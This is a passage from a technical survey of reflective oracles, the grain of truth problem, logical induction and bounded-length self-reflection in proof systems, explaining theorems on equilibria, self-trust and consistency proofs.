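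In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let s be the probability that the matcher chooses heads and t the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher wins with probability t if it chooses heads and 1 − t if it chooses tails, so the formula gives t, and the matcher's query is whether t is above ½. For the mismatcher the formula gives 1 − s, so its query is whether 1 − s is above ½.

If t were above ½, the matcher would always choose heads, so the mismatcher would always choose tails and t would be 0. If t were below ½, the matcher would always choose tails, so the mismatcher would always choose heads and t would be 1. So t must be ½, and s must be ½ for the same reason. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle's answers.

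Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of such agents. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the two conditions for their queries. For any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Conversely, one can construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's probabilities for any finite set of queries, provided the programs those queries concern call the oracle only on queries in that set, and only a limited number of times.

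### The grain of truth problem

The players discussed so far know each other's programs. An agent without this knowledge has to learn how the others behave, and it can learn only behavior that its hypotheses include. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium under two conditions. Each player must act optimally on its beliefs and must give positive prior probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

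*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is another strategy of the same kind, so the class has a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the class.

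Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has this problem on a larger scale. It considers every environment that a program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI.

Leike and colleagues solved the problem by taking as hypotheses all the environments that programs with access to one reflective oracle can generate. The proof has to show that an agent with these hypotheses is itself such a program, and this takes two steps:

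1. The agent predicts by averaging over all its hypotheses, so a program with the oracle must be able to compute this average. Some of the programs being averaged never halt, which leaves gaps in the probabilities, but the oracle fills these gaps consistently.
2. The agent must choose the action with the highest expected value. Estimating the values ever more precisely would not always settle the choice, because no estimate can confirm a tie. The agent instead makes a single query of the kind used in matching pennies, and the answer is random only if both actions are optimal.

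Each such agent therefore considers hypotheses in which its environment contains other agents of the same kind. This lets it learn to predict its equals, but gives it no reason to trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot reproduce.

### When the players learn to play well

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had neither correctly stated nor fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied the missing proof for known, infinitely repeated games. They also extended the framework to players with different sets of actions, and proved that any computable game has a Nash equilibrium that programs with a reflective oracle can play. This includes extensive-form games, in which play takes many moves and each player may see only part of what happens.

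If the players do not know which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough for them to approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give a counterexample in matching pennies, where the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always chooses heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The mismatcher could win every round by learning the pattern, but its prior makes it nearly certain that any deviation would lead to zero reward forever. The matcher has a similar belief, so neither player experiments or discovers its mistake. They never approach an equilibrium, although both players' hypotheses include the true environment.

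Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the players experiment. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the players in any computable game do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. This holds even if the players do not know at first that other players exist.

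These results are consistent with two impossibility theorems that may seem to rule them out. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four natural-looking requirements at once. One requires that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only picks actions that the randomising one plays with more than some minimum probability. A diagonal argument shows that the reflective-oracle class fails this requirement. The class contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one at some step takes an action that this strategy plays with probability 0.

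Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players fail to learn to predict each other if small random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution, are added to their payoffs. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players of matching pennies never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow perturbation by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also fill the gaps left by non-halting programs so that the two actions have exactly equal values. This answers the objection, but convergence then depends on the exact ties the oracle creates, as well as on how the players reason.

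### Computable only in the limit

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any query. Let M be a machine that runs this program on the query (M, ½), without querying the oracle itself, and outputs 0 if the calculated probability is above ½ and 1 otherwise. M is deterministic, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer the query with certainty. An error of at most ⅓ can't move a probability of 0 or 1 across ½, so M always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which is a contradiction.

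However, Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though it can never tell how close its current guesses are. The program works through a list of all queries as follows:

1. At stage k, it assigns probabilities to the first k queries, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ and staying close to the values from the previous stage.
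2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps each. If their outputs already violate one of the oracle's conditions, it rejects the assignment and tries another.
3. If no assignment at this stage is acceptable, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

Each stage has only finitely many choices, and because a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of choices never has to be abandoned. Every choice therefore eventually stops changing. The Nash equilibria and Thompson-sampling strategies built on this oracle are also limit-computable.

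The result also implies that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. Such a program would have to work with the limit-computable oracle too. But the ability to decide halting makes it possible to calculate any limit-computable quantity to a known precision, including that oracle's own probabilities. A liar program could then calculate these probabilities instead of querying the oracle, which would bring back the paradox.

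### Many oracles, and the need to share one

The two conditions do not determine a unique oracle. Suppose a program N queries the oracle about (N, ½) and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes always, never or half the time. Programs that never halt leave even more freedom. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over infinite sequences of symbols, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle allows a program to generate it. Some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

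Which oracle each agent uses matters when agents have to predict one another. Suppose two players both win if their pennies match. It is an equilibrium for both to always choose heads, and another for both to always choose tails. If one player's oracle selects heads and the other's selects tails, each player correctly predicts what a partner with its own oracle would do, but its actual partner does the opposite. If they shared either oracle, they would match on every round.

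Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption seems to be the theory's weakest point as an account of how separate agents come to agree, because the oracle already determines which of several consistent predictions they will all make. It is much easier to accept for one agent predicting itself.

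### Universal agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them, and chooses the present action that looks best given that prediction. They argued that it learns to act like AIXI, assuming that its actual policy was among its hypotheses about itself, but they did not construct a class of hypotheses for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle.

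An agent that predicts its own actions is not necessarily a good model of an agent inside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that several failures commonly attributed to AIXI occur in a variant that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from the universal distribution.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give each agent hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

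Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor oracle, to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. The inductor is the agent's own predictor, a weighted average over all the programs that use the oracle within certain limits. The new oracle answers queries of the form "Given this history, does the inductor give the next bit a probability above p?" Its answers can be random only when the probability is exactly p. Because the predictor and the new oracle depend on each other, the oracle's existence also needed a proof, which Meulemans and colleagues provide. They do not know whether a given prior allows more than one such predictor.

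| | Reflective oracle | Inductor oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the queries | Any program that uses the oracle | The agent's own predictor |
| Probability lost to programs that never halt | Assigned arbitrarily to the outputs | Left out of the predictor |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Queries | Unlimited | A limit set before each output bit |
| Planning | Optimal over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

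The limit on queries prevents agents with the inductor oracle from planning perfectly, but they can look further ahead over time while reducing their errors towards zero. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a group of such agents eventually comes close, with high probability, to a state in which each acts almost optimally by its own beliefs and accurately predicts what it will do and see. The agents' beliefs about actions they never take may still be wrong.

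Agents that always look the same number of steps ahead can do worse. For any fixed number of steps, Meulemans and colleagues constructed a computable environment and a programming language for measuring the simplicity of hypotheses. With these, the agent never learns to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. The construction builds on earlier work on dogmatic priors, like those of the matching pennies players. It works with any oracle or with none, and it applies to Self-AIXI, which looks one step ahead. It also refutes a conjecture by Self-AIXI's designers that the technical condition behind their convergence argument holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. The agent's hypotheses include the true universe throughout, so the failure does not come from the agent being unable to represent itself.

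## Logical inductors and their beliefs about their own prices

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can compute a logical inductor, a kind of reasoner that Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI described in 2016. A logical inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate over time. Their paper *Logical Induction* gives a criterion that defines logical inductors, an algorithm that meets it, and proofs of what follows from it.

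The logical induction criterion deals with uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". The definition of π settles this, so a coherent assignment must give φ probability 0 or 1. Yet someone who has not calculated the digit does better to give φ about 10%. Coherence is usually defended on the grounds that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose probabilities break the rules, but here the bookmaker needs only to know the digit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in finding this standard far too strong, since only a reasoner who knew every logical fact could meet it. They require only that the reasoner not lose money without limit to any bookmaker whose strategy is quick to compute.

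### A market in sentences

On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true. The price Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. The definition has four parts:

- A *market* is a sequence of such prices, one set for each day, that a program can compute.
- A *deductive process* is a program that reveals more theorems each day. For example, on day n it might reveal every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
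- A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices up to and including today's. An efficient trader can write down its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

A trader's net worth depends on which sentences are true, and on any given day many are still undecided. So we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has output so far. Each labelling gives the trader's shares a value, and therefore one possible net worth for the trader.

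Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process reveals that 1+1=2, the trader might lose everything it has spent. From then on each share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the process reveals "φ or ψ", every remaining labelling makes at least one of φ and ψ true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

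A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This rules out any mistake that recurs forever and that an efficient program can detect, because some trader could make an unlimited profit from it. For example, if the price of a sentence φ kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents on every swing. So the price of each sentence φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ), and these limits are coherent for similar reasons.

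The limit is 1 only for sentences the theory proves, and 0 only for those it refutes. Suppose the price of φ fell towards 0 even though the theory does not refute φ. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would own more and more shares of a sentence that might be true.

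Logical inductors also learn to price theorems highly before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for a very long time, and no single proof covers all inputs. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if the deductive process needs vastly longer than n days to confirm it. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than, say, 90 cents and wait for confirmation before buying the next. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than $1 at stake. Where no efficiently computable pattern exists, prices settle on frequencies. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each possible value of a digit about 10%.

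### Traders that cannot use exact prices

Traders respond to today's prices, which must already account for those responses. This circularity allows the threshold liar to arise. Because the market is a program, the language of PA can describe it without a new symbol for its probabilities. Let Prₙ(φ) be the description of the price of φ on day n. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Prₙ(χₙ) is below p.

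Suppose p is 0.5 and a trader buys one share of χₙ if today's price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. Like the bookmaker who bets on the threshold liar, this trader wins at every price, making at least 50 cents a day. If the criterion allowed such traders, no market could satisfy it.

*Logical Induction* therefore requires a trader's purchases to be a continuous function of the prices. The trader must calculate its purchases from prices and rational numbers using only addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted form of division, none of which can create a jump. The closest permitted strategies replace the jump with a ramp. For example, a trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.49 and sell one when it is above 0.51. At a price x in between, it could buy (0.5 − x)/0.01 shares, where a negative number means a sale, so it would make no trade at 0.5.

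*Logical Induction* interprets continuity as finite precision. A trader sees the prices, but a small enough shift in them barely changes its trades. There is no fixed limit on how small the shift must be, since a trader may use a steeper ramp every day. The precision parameter is the width of the ramp, which must be above zero but can shrink as fast as an efficient program can write it down.

In the example of the faulty instrument, the liar sentence referred to an imprecise reading. Here χₙ refers to the exact price, which determines whether χₙ is true. Only the traders, and therefore the beliefs their trades produce, are imprecise.

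*Logical Induction* suggests two alternatives to making trades continuous functions of prices. Traders could respond to a price with a set of acceptable trades, as in Kakutani's theorem. Or, instead of seeing prices, they could draw random truth values for sentences, with each sentence's chance of being true set by the market's probability for it. A trader with finitely many draws could only estimate a price, much like an agent with a faulty instrument.

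### How the algorithm finds prices

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and then sets prices that the combined trader cannot beat. On day n it works as follows:

1. Take the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders.
2. For each trader and each budget of a whole number of dollars, make a version that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
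3. Add all these versions together, with weights that halve for each step down the list and for each extra dollar of budget. The combined trader can lose at most $2.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader's purchases today gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however sentences turn out.

The combined trader gains less than $1 over all days, so it does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and its other parts lose at most $2. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

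The fourth step applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule for adjusting trial prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the trial prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The combined trader deals in only finitely many sentences each day, so the trial prices are points of a finite-dimensional cube. The rule is continuous because the trader is, so it has a fixed point.

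At a fixed point, the trader can buy a sentence only if its price is $1 and sell it only if its price is $0, so it makes no trades at prices in between. Nobody can profit from buying at $1 or selling at $0.

For the liar sentence with p = 0.5, the trader with a jump would move every price below 0.5 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so no price is a fixed point. With the ramp, 0.5 is a fixed point.

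When traders disagree, the fixed point is a compromise. Suppose one trader buys 2 × (0.6 − x) shares of a sentence at price x and another buys 0.3 − x shares. Together they buy 1.5 − 3x, which is zero at x = 0.5. At that price the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The first trader has more influence because it trades twice as much for the same difference in price.

The exact fixed point may not be a rational number, so the algorithm goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough. The margin of 1/2ⁿ dollars in step 4 guarantees that this search succeeds.

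### Knowing today's prices

PA can prove the exact value of Prₙ(φ) by carrying out the market's whole calculation for day n, but the proof is generally too long for the deductive process to reveal by then. So on day n the inductor has to estimate its own prices the same way it estimates the results of other long calculations.

The introspection theorem states how well it does this. Take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write down, two endpoints a and b, and a similarly computable sequence of margins δₙ that shrinks to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

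- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Prₙ(φₙ) < b") is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is not between a − δₙ and b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Prₙ(φₙ) < b") is below εₙ.

The margin δₙ measures how close to an endpoint a price must be before the guarantee lapses, and we may choose it. The error εₙ is the doubt that remains elsewhere, and we may not choose it. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.8, and the margin has shrunk to 0.01 by some late day:

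| Price of φₙ today | Price of "the price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8" |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | Close to 1 |
| 0.605 | No guarantee |
| 0.50 | Close to 0 |

The theorem needs the margin δₙ because the amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with prices. Suppose that on infinitely many days the price of φₙ were well inside the interval, but a share in "a < Prₙ(φₙ) < b" cost 90 cents or less. The share is certain to pay $1. A trader can read today's price of φₙ and buy one of these shares when that price is at least δₙ inside the interval. It must buy less than a full share when the price is closer to an endpoint, and nothing at the endpoint. By waiting for each share to pay before buying the next, it could make an unlimited profit at bounded risk. The same argument, with the trader selling instead of buying, proves the second half of the theorem.

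The outer reflection principle makes Christiano's agent certain that its probability for a sentence lies in any open interval that contains it. The inductor is only nearly certain on any given day, and its price must lie inside the interval by some margin. But its self-knowledge comes from an algorithm instead of an existence proof. By a related theorem, the price the inductor expects φₙ to have on day n differs from the actual price by an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

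The limiting prices P∞ cannot have the outer reflection property about themselves. If they did, P∞ would assign probability 1 to arbitrarily narrow bounds on P∞(φ), for every sentence φ. Since P∞ assigns probability 1 only to theorems, the theory would prove these bounds. A program could then calculate P∞(φ) to any precision by searching for the proofs. But P∞ is coherent, and no program can compute a coherent assignment. The inductor can therefore learn its current price for a sentence without, in general, ever becoming certain of even roughly where that price will end up.

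### Liars about today's price

For any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, the price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows. *Logical Induction* calls this paradox resistance. Two traders enforce it:

1. One buys χₙ when its price is below p. At such a price χₙ is true, so each share pays $1 and the trader makes more than 1 − p.
2. The other sells χₙ when its price is above p. At such a price χₙ is false, so the trader keeps more than p for a worthless share.

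Both must trade less and less as the price approaches p, and stop when it reaches p. If the price were more than some fixed distance from p infinitely often, one of them would exploit the market. The argument still works if the ramps on day n are only 1/2ⁿ wide, so from some day onwards, the price on day n is within 1/2ⁿ of p. The theorem does not give a way to work out when that starts.

*Logical Induction* illustrates this with a story in which a friend has a brain scanner that reads your beliefs with high precision. The friend asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow your probability for this claim will be below 80%. If you grow confident that the claim is true, your probability will be too high for it to be true, so you should lower it. But if you lower it well below 80%, the claim becomes likely to be true, so you should raise it again. Your probability ends up so close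 to 80% that you cannot predict which side of 80% the scanner will show.

When p is 0.8, about 80% of the sentences χ₁, χ₂, … are true, although the algorithm uses no randomness. Each sentence costs about 80 cents. If 90% of them were true in the long run, a trader that bought every one would gain about 10 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. If only 70% were true, a trader could make the same profit by selling every one. The price must therefore be just below 0.8 about four times as often as it is exactly 0.8 or just above, in a pattern that no efficient continuous trader can predict.

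The theorem about frequencies guarantees that the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, but not that it stays there. It does settle at 80% if we count only days far enough apart that the truth of each sentence is known before the market prices the next one. Without this feedback, the market may misjudge a long run of sentences before any trader can learn of the mistake and profit from it.

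On day n, the inductor's beliefs about χₙ closely resemble those of Christiano's agent about the threshold liar, but the inductor's uncertainty is temporary. After day n, the deductive process eventually determines what that day's price was, and the price of χₙ then moves to 0 or 1.

A bookmaker who can act on the exact price still beats the inductor every day by following the strategy with a jump, and Christiano's assignment has the same weakness. The inductor's guarantee against exploitation covers only opponents whose trades vary continuously with the price. Any reasoner with definite prices is vulnerable to the strategy with a jump, so the weakness is not specific to this algorithm.

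### Trusting later prices

An inductor's later prices reflect more theorems and more traders. Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. *Logical Induction* proves that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the price the inductor expects φₙ to have on day f(n). A well-trained inductor therefore doesn't price φₙ low today while expecting a high price later, because it would already have raised the price.

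The self-trust theorem adds a condition about what the later price will be. Roughly, given that the later price of φₙ will be above p, the inductor's present expectation for φₙ is at least about p. For the exact statement, define a weight w that depends on the later price of φₙ:

- w is 0 if the later price is p or less.
- w is 1 if the later price is above p + δₙ.
- In between, w rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

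Let Eₙ stand for the inductor's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w) − an error that shrinks to 0

Suppose p is 0.95 and the inductor currently assigns φₙ a probability of only 30%, but assigns a probability of about 20% to later giving φₙ more than 95%, so that Eₙ(w) is 0.2. Then Eₙ(φₙ × w) must be at least about 0.19. Dividing by 0.2, the inductor's expectation for φₙ in the cases where it will later be confident is at least about 0.95, so it treats its later confidence as good evidence for φₙ.

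The division also magnifies the error. If the inductor assigns only a one-in-a-thousand chance to being confident later, dividing turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 1, which makes the inequality trivial. So the theorem is informative only when the expected weight on later confidence does not shrink to 0.

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false, just as it makes the philosophers' Trust principle fail. Let ψₙ be true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 0.5. Its price today is about 0.5, so the inductor gives a probability of about 0.5 to the later price being 0.5 or more. A sharp version of the theorem would require it to give at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the conjunction "ψₙ is true, and its later price is 0.5 or more". But this conjunction is contradictory, and the inductor learns to price such sentences near 0.

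The softened threshold removes the conflict. By the argument for paradox resistance, the later price will exceed 0.5 by at most a tiny fraction of δₙ, so the weight w and both sides of the inequality are close to 0. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, w is close to 1, and the theorem correctly implies that ψₙ has a price of at least about 0.4.

The inductor can thus trust its future self in general while disagreeing with it about a paradox. If it learned that the later price of ψₙ would be exactly 0.5, it would give ψₙ a price near 0. If it learned only that the later price would be extremely close to 0.5, it would give ψₙ a price of about 0.5.

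The theorem is about a single market and its own later prices. Using logical inductors to build agents that would choose successors like themselves requires further guarantees, because a successor may reason differently and will also act.

### Trust in the axioms

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove that it is consistent. An inductor for PA comes close to believing it, one length of proof at a time. Let f be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor's price for

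"PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1, provided that PA is in fact consistent. This follows from the inductor's ability to anticipate theorems. Each of these sentences is provable, since a finite search through all proofs of that length would confirm it. The sentence is also short, because it contains a description of f instead of the number f(n). An inductor can therefore trust PA for proofs far longer than any computer could check.

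This would be a modest achievement on its own, because a program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would do just as well on consistent theories. But that program would also accept an inconsistent theory until the contradiction turned up, while an inductor learns to predict inconsistency before then. If an efficient program lists only inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

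An inductor for PA can also come in this way to trust theories stronger than PA, such as the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent.

The inductor never becomes certain of the general statement that no PA proof of any length derives a contradiction, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The statement's limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The deductive process never rules out nonstandard numbers, one of which might encode a "proof" of a contradiction. The inductor only continues to allow for nonstandard numbers, whereas Christiano's agent is certain that it is dealing with them.

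In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed as a requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general statement as it sees more and more of its instances confirmed. No computable method can meet this requirement and also have beliefs that are coherent in the limit. The inductor's remaining doubt about PA is therefore a consequence of being computable, at least for a reasoner that is to become coherent.

An inductor's trust in PA is also different from trust in itself. The consistency theorem is about PA, the source of the inductor's theorems, but many of the inductor's prices go beyond what any theorem supports.

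### Guarantees without dates

All these theorems describe what happens eventually, and for proofs of single sentences there is no general way to calculate when. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any error ε and name a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Search for a proof of φ.
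2. For ε = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, search for a day after the named one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds once ε is small enough. Running both searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems. No algorithm can do this, so no such program exists for any logical inductor.

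The criterion also doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of days. In another example from *Logical Induction*, the market on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 but ψ alone at 0.01. The usual formula would then give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ. Someone who consults an inductor only once therefore has no guarantee that the answer is sensible.

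This is also why the theorems concern sequences of sentences. The price of the single sentence "on day 50, the price of φ is above 0.7" will eventually be right, once the deductive process has worked out what happened on day 50. On day 50 itself, it could be badly wrong if the inductor has not yet learned how sentences about its prices relate to the prices. The introspection theorem implies only that if one such sentence comes up every day, the inductor will eventually start to price them accurately.

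These limits weaken the self-trust theorem more than they weaken paradox resistance. An approximate belief about a liar sentence does little harm because its exact value rarely matters. But a reasoner most needs self-trust in unfamiliar, one-off situations, where it has not been able to learn from a long series of similar cases.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by brute-force search. To enforce the traders' budgets, it goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences they have traded, and a hundred sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Using a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, would make the inductor faster, but it would miss more patterns. A user cannot direct the algorithm to focus on one question, because it has no mechanism for allocating computation among questions. It also does not choose actions, though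 later proposals such as bounded rational inductive agents adapt some of its ideas to do so.

*Logical Induction* presents its algorithm as an ideal to compare other methods against, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which averages over all computable hypotheses. Solomonoff's theory is uncomputable, but practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones. Levine, in 2026, describes the original version of logical induction, with polynomial-time traders, as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The 2016 paper also sketched a practical experiment that would restrict the market to a narrow domain and very fast traders, then find approximately stable prices by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. The experiment would test how well such a market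 learns logical patterns in a realistic amount of time, which the theorems leave open.

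## Proof systems that reason about their own short proofs

A logical inductor copes with limited computing time by using prices in place of proofs. An agent could instead keep using proofs but accept only short ones. Any real agent has to do something like this, because no computer can search proofs of every length. Löb's theorem is about provability with no limit on proof length, so it might not apply when the length is limited.

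The sentence □ₖφ says "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", where k is the agent's budget. For any particular φ and k, a finite search settles whether □ₖφ is true, since there are only finitely many strings of k symbols or fewer. The sentence □φ, which sets no limit on proof length, is true exactly when □ₖφ is true for some k.

### One fixed budget

For any sentence φ and any particular k, PA proves

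□ₖφ → φ

There are two cases:

1. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ and therefore proves the implication.
2. If φ has no such proof, PA can confirm this by going through every string of up to k symbols. PA then proves that □ₖφ is false, which also proves the implication.

The argument for the second case does not work for proofs of unlimited length, because no finite check can rule out all of them. When φ is 0=1, the implication means that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols. PA therefore proves its own reliability for proofs up to any particular length, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so for proofs of unlimited length.

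The liar paradox is harmless here too. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that is true exactly when D has no proof in PA of at most k symbols. If D had such a proof, PA would have proved a falsehood. So D has no such proof, which makes it true. PA can prove this by checking every string of at most k symbols, so D is provable, but only with a longer proof. An agent that believes exactly what it can prove in at most k symbols never believes D, although D follows from its axioms.

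Checking every string is infeasible because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives more than 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols. A limited agent needs a much shorter proof of its own reliability, ideally one that fits within its budget.

### How long the proofs must be

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The sentence is short even when n is huge, because n takes only about log n binary digits to write. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that within any one system of arithmetic, the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least nᵋ symbols, for some ε greater than 0. He also asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the answers.

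The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the system needs n² symbols to verify a given proof of n symbols, and let D be the liar sentence above with a budget of n.

1. If D had a proof of at most n symbols, the system could verify that proof in n² symbols and so prove that D is false. Together with the proof of D, this would be a contradiction of slightly more than n² symbols.
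2. So if there is no contradiction of about n² symbols, D has no proof of at most n symbols, and D is true. The system can carry out this reasoning in a short proof.
3. A proof of Con(n²) therefore yields a proof of D that is only slightly longer. Since every proof of D has more than n symbols, the proof of Con(n²) must have roughly n symbols or more.

With these figures, any proof of Con(1,000,000) has at least about 1,000 symbols. A cheaper way to verify proofs would give a higher bound.

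The upper bound comes from defining truth for only some sentences. By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for those. So for each n, PA can prove that the axioms used in such a proof are true and that the rules preserve truth. It can then conclude that every line is true, and since 0=1 is not true, that no line is 0=1. Pudlák showed that the length of this argument grows only polynomially with n, both for PA and for the standard axioms of set theory.

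The same method gives reasonably short proofs of □ₙφ → φ, because if every line of a proof is true, so is its last line, φ. Rineke Verbrugge and Albert Visser studied this "small reflection principle" in 1994 and showed that even a weak system of arithmetic can prove that every instance of the principle is provable.

These bounds do not settle whether an agent with budget k can prove Con(k) in k symbols. A proof of √k symbols would fit, and a proof of k³ symbols would not. The gap is narrower in proof systems with a rule for naming an object that has been shown to exist. In these systems, the shortest proof of Con(k) has at least about k/(log k)² symbols, and for many systems with finitely many axioms it has at most a constant times k. For k = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the range is from about 2,500 to 1,000,000 symbols. So the agent's axioms guarantee that its short proofs are reliable,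 but the agent may have to exceed its budget to prove this.

### Proofs about a stronger system

Proof lengths change when one system reasons about another. If a system T proves that a system S is consistent, it can prove "S has no contradiction of at most n symbols" in only about log n symbols, by putting n into the general statement. Pudlák points out that Gödel's second theorem follows. If PA proved its own consistency, Con(n) would have proofs of logarithmic length, contradicting Friedman's lower bound.

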